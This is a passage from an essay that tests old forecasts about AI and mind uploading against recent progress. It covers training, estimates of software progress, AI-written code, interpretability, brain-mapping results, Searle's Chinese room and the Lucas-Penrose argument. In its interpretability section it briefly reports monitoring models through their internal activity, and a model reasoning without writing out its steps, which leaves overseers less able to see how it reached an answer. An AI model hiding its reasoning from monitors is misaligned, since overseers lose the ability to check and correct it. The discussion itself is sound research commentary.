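Neither Lanier nor Kurzweil gave much weight to neural networks, the method that worked. Lanier dismissed them. Kurzweil, who used them in his work on pattern recognition, noted that they could make a system more complex without making it more brittle, but he presented them as one part of his plan to copy the brain.

In an ordinary program, a person writes each step. To make a language model, programmers write a fairly short program that sets up a network of billions of adjustable numbers and trains it on text. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program compares these probabilities with the word that follows, works out whether raising or lowering each number would have reduced the error, and adjusts the number slightly in that direction. After trillions of words, the network can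 write grammatically, although nobody has given it any rules of grammar.

Training differs from the evolution that Lanier had tried, because random variation finds improvements only by chance, whereas training calculates which way to change every number at once. He was right that evolving programs was a dead end, at least as a way to general improvement, but wrong to suppose that people would otherwise have to write the intelligent program themselves, since they only had to write the program that trains it.

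Training also avoids much of the brittleness. A language model usually understands a misspelled question, while an ordinary program may reject a file over a missing comma. Old numbers don't pile up as old code does, because developers can train a new network from scratch. The trade-off between fast change and deep change has also turned out not to be a general law. The basic design of today's language models, the transformer, dates from 2017, and the models typically run on Linux, the operating system Lanier despaired of. On top of these slow-changing layers, models went in a few years from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous theorems.

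Slater's writing assistant now exists too. He was right that programmers didn't understand meaning well enough to write one, and it was eventually built without that understanding. But he seems to have been wrong that the PCs of 1998 were powerful enough, because the models that do the job well need vastly more power. He blamed a shortage of software, but the shortage was largely of computing power and text to learn from.

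When something unexpected happens, ordinary software often stops with an error message, whereas a learned program such as a language model may produce a fluent wrong answer. For someone doing a company's accounts, the crash might be less harmful, because they would notice it.

Programs that learn also need steep increases in computing power to improve. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text with a number called the loss, part of which no amount of training can remove. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the removable part shrinks very slowly, in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.093. Halving it takes about 1,700 times as much computing (2 to the power of 1/0.093), or about 90 times with a more favourable published estimate of the exponent, 0.154. At the slower rate, Lanier's million-fold increase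 would reduce the removable loss to a little over a quarter of what it was, so his arithmetic applies to learned programs too. But he could not have known that modest reductions in loss would bring such large gains in what the programs can do.

### How fast has AI software improved?

Lanier relied on his laptop and his experience, but researchers have since measured progress in AI software directly. They estimate how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model of the same ability. By this measure, software has improved very fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that puts the gain at twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a fourfold to eightfold annual gain, based on models in Meta's Llama family. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, reviews such estimates in *The least understood driver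 of AI progress* and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to 50-fold.

Epoch AI's reviewer finds it hard to believe that language models become ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. Either the estimates are wrong, or much of the gain comes from something other than new algorithms.

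A widely cited estimate held that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by replacing the improved components of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measuring how much more computing the model then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Their combined improvement was also smaller than their separate gains suggested. Multiplying those gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for changes the team didn't test, the total improvement for small models was less than 100-fold.

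Their proposed explanation is that some improvements matter more in larger models. Transformers beat LSTMs by a modest factor in small experiments, but the advantage widened as the team used more computing. Projected to the computing typical of notable models in 2023, which was far less than the largest models used, the advantage reached a factor of about 350. Developers also learned to balance the size of a model against the amount of text they train it on, which gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. These two changes make up 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct (measured in logarithms, so that multiplicative gains can be added). Epoch AI points out that the projection extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and calls this heroic.

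Better data may account for much of the rest. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) contrasts the recent model Qwen3 with the older Llama 2. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of artificial mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea by training small models with every combination of seven model designs and seven text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. The newest text made training 12 times more efficient, and the newest design made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they made it about 15 times more efficient, a gain of 1.57 times a year.

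| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Llama models | 4 to 8 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Algorithms | 2 to 6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small models, 2012–2023 | At most 1.5 times |
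| Moore's law, doubling every 18 months | Chips | 1.59 times |

Even the lowest figures in this table are close to the pace of Moore's law, and the others are well above it. Lanier's claim that software can't keep up with hardware has therefore proved wrong for AI. But he was partly right about how the two are related. If Gundlach and colleagues are correct, much of what looks like better software comes from running a few old ideas on ever larger computers, and this improvement would slow if developers could no longer get more computing power. Patel and Han similarly suggest that new designs were valuable mainly because they kept big training runs from breaking down, which made larger amounts of computing usable.

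Progress has not slowed in 2026. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since February than between 2022 and 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum contributor gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger models successfully, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research took effect at once. If so, the recent rate is partly catch-up, and extrapolating it far into the future would be a mistake.

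Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards success. The omission matters because OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to models trained to reason at length before they answer. That was a change in software, and it came when the computing used for training was not growing much.

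### When machines write the code

Learned programs now write ordinary programs as well, which bears on Brooks's prediction. In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October, Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If code volume measured productivity, this increase would far exceed Brooks's tenfold gain, in a fifth of the time.

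A count of contributions measures volume, however, and Wirth's complaint was that volume is a poor guide to value. The count doesn't show how many contributions were necessary, how many contain mistakes or how hard they will be for the next person to change. By Brooks's formula, automating all the typing in a job where typing is half the work would only double the output. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the code instead of writing it line by line, so they still do some of the deciding that Brooks considered the hard part.

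Controlled trials give a better idea of the effect on people's work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down experienced programmers working on open-source projects. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models speed developers up materially, though it also warns of a problem with the trial method. This reversal within about a year matters more here than the exact size of the gain. Brooks based his doubts about AI on the systems of his day, which followed rules supplied by human experts. Today's models can also propose a design, test it and revise it, so they have begun to take over parts of the essential work. His formula sets no limit on a tool that does both the essential work and the rest.

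### The old code is still there

Lanier's argument has aged best where it concerns code already in use. PHP, a programming language from the 1990s, runs on an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web reported that on October 21, 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of models from OpenAI and Google. Word had leaked early, and many feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the repairs. According to TechTarget, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

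This is much like the brittleness and lock-in Lanier described. Two mistakes in one widely used piece of software put a large part of the web at risk, and the software's users couldn't easily switch to something else. AI made the flaws easier to find, but every site that ran the faulty version still needed the fix. The damage was limited at first. By October 26, according to SC Media UK, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

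Language models depend on this older layer too. A model may tolerate a misspelled request, but the code it writes has to run on conventional software, where a misplaced character can still stop a program. If companies produce many times as much code, they will also have many times as much to maintain. Lanier predicted that under these conditions maintaining computers would occupy almost everyone alive, on "a planet of helpdesks". He didn't consider that software might do the maintenance. Models already find and repair faults in code that people wrote decades ago, and how much of his prediction comes true will depend on whether they can do so faster than they add new faults.

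## Must we understand the mind before we can build one?

Lanier complained in 2000 that nobody knew how to write an intelligent program. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), written for MIT Technology Review, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves gave a reason to think nobody would know for a long time. Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had started an institute for brain research, and Greaves was a computer scientist who worked for him. They argued that writing such a program requires a science of human thought, and that this science gets harder as it advances.

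### The complexity brake

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) sets the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of brain science, which is unlikely.
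4. Duplicating a brain takes more than a good scan. The builders also need to know how the parts behave, and that knowledge is not growing exponentially.
5. AI research is far from creating an equivalent, and it isn't speeding up enough to do so in time.
6. Human-level AI will therefore not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves also held that nobody could write the software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". That makes the first route the most important, because the other two depend on it.

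The "complexity brake" is their name for a pattern they saw throughout the study of nature. As scientists go deeper, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. The brain is an extreme case because evolution has shaped each of its structures for a particular job over millions of years. Breakthroughs in brain science also come irregularly, and some force researchers to revise what they thought was settled, as the discovery that the adult brain keeps rewiring itself did.

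They compared the duplication route to simulating a bird's flight, an example that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* picked out. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy is not enough, because the programmer must also know how the parts work together.

Allen and Greaves accepted that human-level AI is possible, because a brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys the laws of physics. But they thought the complexity brake would delay it, and they expected people at the end of this century to still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

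Wladawsky-Berger (2015), a former IBM executive, called Allen and Greaves's reply to Kurzweil the most thoughtful he had seen. AI Impacts was less convinced, because Allen and Greaves measured neither how much progress was needed nor how fast researchers were making it. Even slow progress might have been enough in the 34 years that remained.

### How much of the brain is in the genome?

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that software had also improved, citing a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. But that was a well-defined mathematical problem, and Allen and Greaves were worried about problems that nobody could yet define.

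His main answer was that the brain can't be as complicated as they supposed, because the genome is too small to specify it. He had made the calculation several times before:

- The human genome has three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes.
- Much of this is repetition, and compression reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
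- About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code.

Many commercial programs are longer than the genome's instructions for building a brain. The genome has no room for a separate design for every circuit, so Kurzweil concluded that the brain must repeat a few designs many times. By his count, for example, one module of four types of neuron recurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum.

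The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this calculation a year earlier in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He objected that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and the conditions under which cells use them, not a design for the brain. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, so getting from the genome to a brain would require simulating that whole process.

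Myers illustrated the difficulty with a protein called RHEB, a chain of only 184 amino acids, which he reckoned Kurzweil would count as about 12 bytes. RHEB activates one group of proteins and inhibits another, and together these proteins help control how cells grow and multiply. Biologists discovered this by altering one protein at a time and measuring the effect on the others, not by reading the sequence.

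Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain by decoding the genome, and was only using the genome's size to put a limit on the brain's complexity. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, rejected the limit too. He argued that you can't work out how much information it takes to make the operating systems and games that run on an Intel chip by counting its transistors.

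The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. In his 2001 reply to Lanier, Kurzweil had already estimated that describing the brain's connections would take a million times more information than the genome holds. He explained the difference by saying that the genome specifies processes, which begin randomly and then organise themselves. The neurologist Steven Novella took a middle position in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), holding that development and the environment both add information to the brain.

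A small genome suggests that a short recipe for a brain exists, at least for a cell that already has the chemistry to follow it. But we can know that a recipe is short without knowing what it is. A program of a few lines can print a billion digits of π, yet someone who had never heard of π and saw only the digits might never work out the program. Kurzweil's calculation therefore weakens the claim that every circuit is unique, but it doesn't make the brain much easier to understand.

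### The neural code

The science journalist John Horgan made a related objection in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008). Neurons communicate mainly by electrical pulses, and Horgan argued that nobody knows the "neural code", the rules by which patterns of pulses stand for a face, a memory or a decision. Without those rules, a researcher with a recording of every pulse would be like someone who has measured every voltage in a computer but doesn't know what the ones and zeros mean.

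Scientists do know parts of the neural code. In the 1920s the physiologist Edgar Adrian found that sensory nerves signal a stronger stimulus by firing faster. Later experiments suggested that the exact timing of pulses also matters, and so does whether groups of neurons fire together. Horgan thought the brain might use many codes at once, and that each person's codes might differ and change with experience.

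That would be a serious obstacle to reading someone's memories from a scan. It is less clearly an obstacle to copying the person, since a computer can copy a disk without interpreting the files on it. But whoever copies a brain needs to know which physical details to include, so Allen and Greaves's point about the bird still applies.

### The premise that failed

Within days, Cannon (2011) challenged the argument at its weakest point in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He replied that the singularity does not require understanding, because people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. He was right that understanding isn't required but, like Kurzweil, he expected the software to come from brain scans.

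Language models get their abilities from text. Programmers can train one without a theory of memory or reasoning, and they can't predict what any of its adjustable numbers will represent. AI companies took the third route in the numbered argument and built something from scratch. Whether or not today's models match people at everything, they can hold a conversation, write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and nobody had to explain first how people do these things.

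There were already reasons in 2011 to doubt that we must understand the mind before we can build one. Evolution produced minds without a theory of them, as Hertling later pointed out. Engineers had used steam engines to pump water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory of them in 1824.

Protein research offers a closer parallel. Myers had called predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence "an essential first step", and in 2010 nobody could do it. He correctly predicted that no computer would derive all of a protein's functions from its sequence by 2020. But in November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted most of the shapes in a standard test about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. This neural network learned from proteins whose shapes were already known, and it did not give biologists a full account of how the chain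 folds.

John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks, but this does little to support Allen and Greaves's prediction that AI would need "some new Nobel-quality theories". The work dates from the 1980s, so the theories were already about 25 years old when Allen and Greaves wrote. The theories also describe how networks can store patterns and learn, and leave human thought largely unexplained.

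Allen and Greaves were predicting what machines would be able to do. Their argument therefore also can't be defended by saying that language models don't really have minds, which is a claim about whether a computer can understand anything.

Allen and Greaves did make one good point when they blamed AI's slow progress partly on the order in which researchers built knowledge into their systems. Children start with general knowledge of the world and then add knowledge of particular subjects, whereas AI researchers had built systems with deep knowledge of narrow subjects and hoped to combine them into something general. Developers of language models later reversed the order, training a model first on text about almost everything and then on particular skills.

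Kurzweil's account of the brain also fits these models better than his forecast does. He describes a small genome followed by a lifetime of learning, and the models similarly come from a short training program that takes in an enormous amount of outside information. Myers's objection applies to them too, because nobody can tell from the training program what the finished network will be able to do. Developers have to test it, much as biologists had to test RHEB.

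### Understanding comes second, if it comes

The complexity brake was a claim about understanding, and it has held up much better on that subject. The field of interpretability tries to find out how large language models work, but Anthropic admits on its research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand the company's models completely by breaking each one into components and describing how these produce its behaviour. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proven difficult and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Researchers have had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models,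 but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Urgency partly explains the change, so the change isn't simply an admission of defeat. But one of the pressures Lindsey describes is somewhat like a complexity brake. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models get better at this, people learn less about how a model reached an answer by reading what it writes.

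Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems whose solutions the team can measure.

These researchers have advantages that neuroscientists lack. They can read every number in the network, record all of its activity, switch off a single artificial neuron and repeat an experiment exactly. If they still can't fully explain the network, Allen and Greaves were probably right to expect slow progress on a living brain.

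Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks pessimism about understanding neural networks has gone too far. Many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, partly because a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. When he and others first studied that model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He finds that ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of adjustable numbers.

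Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and understanding most of the neurons individually is not the same as understanding what they do together. If he is right, the brake is weaker for artificial networks than the two companies' experience suggests. Even so, people would have built the machines before understanding them, whereas Allen and Greaves thought the understanding had to come first.

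### From worm to fly to mouse

The "complexity brake" argument has held up best in the study of real brains. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into recording neurons' activity, mapping their connections, and building computer models. Mapping has made the most visible progress.

| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have mapped in full detail |
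|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system (1986) |
| Male fruit fly | 166,000 | The brain and nerve cord (2026) |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About a cubic millimetre of visual cortex (2025) |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex (2024) |

The Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Google and their partners made the fly map, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives the number of neurons, and BriefTea's *Google maps fruit fly brain after ten-year project* puts the connections between them at 125 million. The neurons and connections all belong to a single animal, according to Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*, so a researcher can follow a pathway from the brain into the nerve cord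 without switching to a map of another fly.

Myers complained that Kurzweil never gave a starting point or a rate for his exponential growth in knowledge of the brain. Neuron counts give a crude version of both. Between 1986 and 2026, the largest complete map of a nervous system grew from 302 neurons to a fly's 166,000, a factor of 550. That is about nine doublings, or one every 4.4 years. A human brain has about 520,000 times as many neurons as the fly, which is another 19 doublings. At the same rate, the first complete map of a human brain would come around 2110.

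A trend drawn through two points is weak evidence, and the pace could easily change. Neural networks now do much of the tracing of cells through microscope images, so AI that nobody fully understands is already helping people study the brain. Allen and Greaves didn't allow for that. But the calculation shows why we can conclude very little from "exponential" growth without knowing how long each doubling takes.

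A map is also only a beginning. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years, yet they still can't reproduce its behaviour faithfully in a computer. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) investigated one reason in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, recorded how the others responded, and found that the wiring diagram did not predict the results well. Some signals travelled outside the mapped connections, through chemicals that one cell releases and distant cells detect. Allen and Greaves had warned of this kind of difficulty.

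Research on the fly has been more encouraging. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the brain emulation report, led a team that turned an earlier map of a female fly's brain into a simple computer model. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons a real fly needs to start feeding. The wiring diagram succeeded here, though only on one narrow piece of behaviour. In 2018, Collins wrote in *The case for emulating insect brains* that simulating a human brain was unfeasible but that people could build a realistic virtual insect within 20 years. That forecast still looks reasonable.

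According to BriefTea, hobbyists are already training simulated fly brains to play the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. If this training changes the strengths of the connections until the network plays well, the network keeps the fly's wiring but no longer behaves as the fly did.

Mouse research shows the brake working much as Allen and Greaves described. Most maps divided the mouse's motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement, into a primary and a secondary area. *Most Detailed Map of the Mouse Motor Cortex* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study that compared 547 experiments tracing where signals from this region go. The study found 16 subregions, and it found that the primary and secondary areas work together when they send signals to the brainstem and spinal cord. Scientists had believed that one area ranked above the other. Allen's brain institute took part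 in the study. The institute has also reported, in *out of the blue – and into the rest of the brain*, finding the longest brain cell anyone has measured in a mouse.

So there was more to know than people had thought, and they had to revise their beliefs. But two further methods produced the same 16 subregions, which suggests that the researchers are getting closer to a stable answer on this question.

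### What is left for uploading

Uploading is the part of the forecast that can't avoid these problems, because a person who hopes to survive as software needs a copy of their own brain, not a generic one or a network trained until it seemed right. Myers pointed out that a simulation with identical modules throughout the cortex would lose the differences between cells that distinguish one person's brain from another's.

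The worm experiments also support Naam's doubt that a wiring diagram is enough. Stross raises a further worry about what a mind would do without a body.

Kurzweil expected brain scanning to lead to both human-level AI and immortality. Language models let companies pursue human-level AI without simulating a brain, but people who hope to live on as software still need that simulation. Kurzweil's chatbot of his father draws on his father's papers rather than a brain scan, so it contains only what his father wrote down.

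## Can a computer understand anything?

People built language models without having to explain thought first. Some philosophers think a computer is the wrong kind of thing to have a mind, so an explanation would not have helped. John Searle gave the best-known argument for this view in 1980, and other critics have argued from mathematical logic, the human body and the behaviour of complex systems.

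These arguments set different limits on computers. Searle was willing to suppose that a computer could answer questions as well as any person, and denied only that it would understand its answers. Most of the others predicted that computers would never do certain things that people can do, and computers have since done some of them.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked only what he called "strong AI", the claim that the right program gives a computer a mind. He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers only as a tool for studying the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares the usefulness of simulated thought on this view to that of simulated weather.

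Searle's example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate it, they infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants. Some researchers said that the program therefore understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories.

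Searle imagined doing the program's job by hand:

1. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters are meaningless squiggles to him.
2. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing. They call these a script, a story and some questions, but he doesn't know that.
3. He also has a set of rules in English. They tell him how to match characters by their shapes and which characters to send back. The rules are the program.
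4. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
6. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

If the people outside also send him stories in English, he answers those equally well, and this time he understands them. Nobody outside can tell the difference, but Searle thinks it is obvious to the man inside. Searle concludes that a program only manipulates symbols by their shapes (syntax), and that no amount of syntax is enough for knowing what the symbols mean (semantics).

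Searle said that brains are machines, that an artificial machine sufficiently like a brain could think, and that Martians might think with a different chemistry. He denied that running a program is enough for thought, whatever machine runs it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target was functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, not its material.

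### Replies from Berkeley, Yale and MIT

Searle tried the argument on AI researchers and labelled their replies by where he had heard them. The systems reply came from Berkeley, his own university. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

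That answer has a gap, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's brain weighs about one and a half kilos, though the man weighs 80. Similarly, something in his head might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle found this absurd. He wrote that the supposed Chinese part of the man knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", while the English part knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. But his opponents deny exactly this, so he has restated his position without defending it. His stronger objection is that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute.

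Our intuitions about Searle's room may also be unreliable, because nobody can picture the work involved. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers does roughly two trillion multiplications and additions to produce one word. A man doing one per second without sleep would need about 63,000 years per word. Searle could fairly reply that speed has nothing to do with meaning. Even so, imagining someone leafing through a rule book is a poor guide to whether a process on that scale could understand anything.

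Researchers at Yale offered the robot reply. They argued that if the computer were put in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would connect with the things they stand for. Searle pointed out that they were conceding that shuffling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know that, and to him they are just more squiggles. The systems reply applies here too, since the robot might understand the symbols even if the man inside it doesn't.

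The brain simulator reply, from Berkeley and MIT, is the one most relevant to mind uploading. It imagines a program that copies every signal between neurons in the brain of a Chinese speaker, and argues that if the speaker understands Chinese, the program must too. Searle responds by replacing the man's rule book with a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man opens and closes the valves until the right answer comes out. Searle thinks neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the signals but not the brain's physical power to produce a mind.

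David Chalmers offers a counter-example to the claim that computer chips can't support a mind. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and the person goes on talking exactly as before. If the chips can't support a mind, understanding must either vanish when a single chip is installed or fade away while the person keeps saying that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. Searle discussed a similar case in a 1992 book and accepted that the mind might shrink to nothing while the behaviour carried on. His position is consistent, but it means nobody could detect the loss by watching the person or asking them questions.

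Searle's argument therefore doesn't refute Good's five steps, as Chalmers pointed out in 2010. The steps require only a machine that produces better designs, and Searle already assumes that the man in the room produces perfect answers. The argument matters much more to someone who plans to survive death as software, because if Searle is right, the upload will talk like the person but won't be conscious.

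### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a related argument about language models. They imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

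The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a new catapult for coconuts, it can reply with praise, because it has seen similar messages receive praise. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't work out what to suggest and gives itself away.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker wants to communicate by them, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained on text alone is given only the words, and so cannot learn the relation. Searle made a similar claim about all programs. Bender and Koller's argument applies only to those trained on text alone, so a system that also had pictures or a body might do better.

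Bender and Koller also tested GPT-2 on the bear scenario. In one reply, it said the victim would not get away with this. GPT-2 could not reliably finish the sentence "Three plus five equals" either, and Bender and Koller suggested that no system trained purely on text would reliably do so. That prediction failed within the year, when GPT-3, trained only on text, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples. Any current assistant will give sensible advice about bears.

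They could still say that a model adds without knowing what a number is. But the story persuades mainly because the octopus fails to help with the bear. Readers who see it fail will readily agree that it was missing something all along. If it gave good advice, they would find it harder to say what was missing.

### Does a model picture what it describes?

Researchers have looked inside networks to see whether they hold anything besides patterns of words. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to make legal moves almost without error. Li's team could also read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that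 it was using its internal board to choose moves.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time, but the street map implied by their answers was full of roads that don't exist, some passing over other roads at impossible angles. When the team closed one percent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. In 2025, Vafa and others trained a network to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted them well, but when the team adapted it to calculate the forces involved, the results did not follow Newton's law of gravity or any other sensible law.

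Supporters of machine understanding can argue that the Othello network answers Bender and Koller, since it learned about a board from nothing but strings of symbols. Sceptics can argue that the taxi networks had a large collection of tricks that failed when a detour was needed. Both descriptions seem right for the networks they describe. Taxi networks trained on random routes, which reach unusual parts of the city, had better maps than those trained only on sensible journeys. All of these networks were small and trained on only one subject, so they are weak evidence about a model trained on most of what people have written.

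Even a perfect internal map wouldn't have persuaded Searle that a computer understands anything, because he would have seen the map as more symbols. These experiments address the narrower question of whether a network can learn facts about the world from text, and the Othello result shows that it sometimes can.

### A limit from logic

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that mathematics itself shows that minds are not machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. The argument runs as follows:

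1. A machine that proves theorems follows fixed rules, so everything it can prove belongs to some formal system, a set of axioms and rules of proof. Call the system F.
2. Suppose F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and that it includes simple arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a formula G in F that means, in effect, "F cannot prove this formula."
3. If F could prove G, it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G. A consistent system can't do that, so F can't prove G.
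4. But this is exactly what G means, so G is true.
5. We have just seen that G is true, and the machine can't prove it.
6. The same reasoning works against any machine, so no machine is a complete model of the human mind.

Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians understand things by a process no computer can carry out, and he looked for that process in quantum effects inside neurons.

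The standard objection is to step 5. We know that G is true only if we know that F is consistent, and the argument gives us no way of knowing that. We can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that as well. The machine can't prove that F is consistent, but if F described all of a person's mathematical reasoning, it would be so large and complicated that the person couldn't prove it either. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection before Lucas published.

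Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few logical laws that seemed certain to him. In 1902, while the second volume of his work was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the laws led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that people who find a contradiction give something up, whereas an inconsistent machine would prove everything. But a programmer could write a program that withdraws a claim when it finds a contradiction.

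Another philosopher, C. H. Whiteley, produced a Gödel sentence for Lucas, roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that the rest of us have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

If the argument worked, it would rule out much more than Searle's would. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* says it would refute "strong artificial intelligence", by which it means human-level AI. Lucas himself claimed less. He allowed that people might one day make something out of silicon with a mind of its own, but he thought it would no longer be a machine in his sense.

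### Skill without rules

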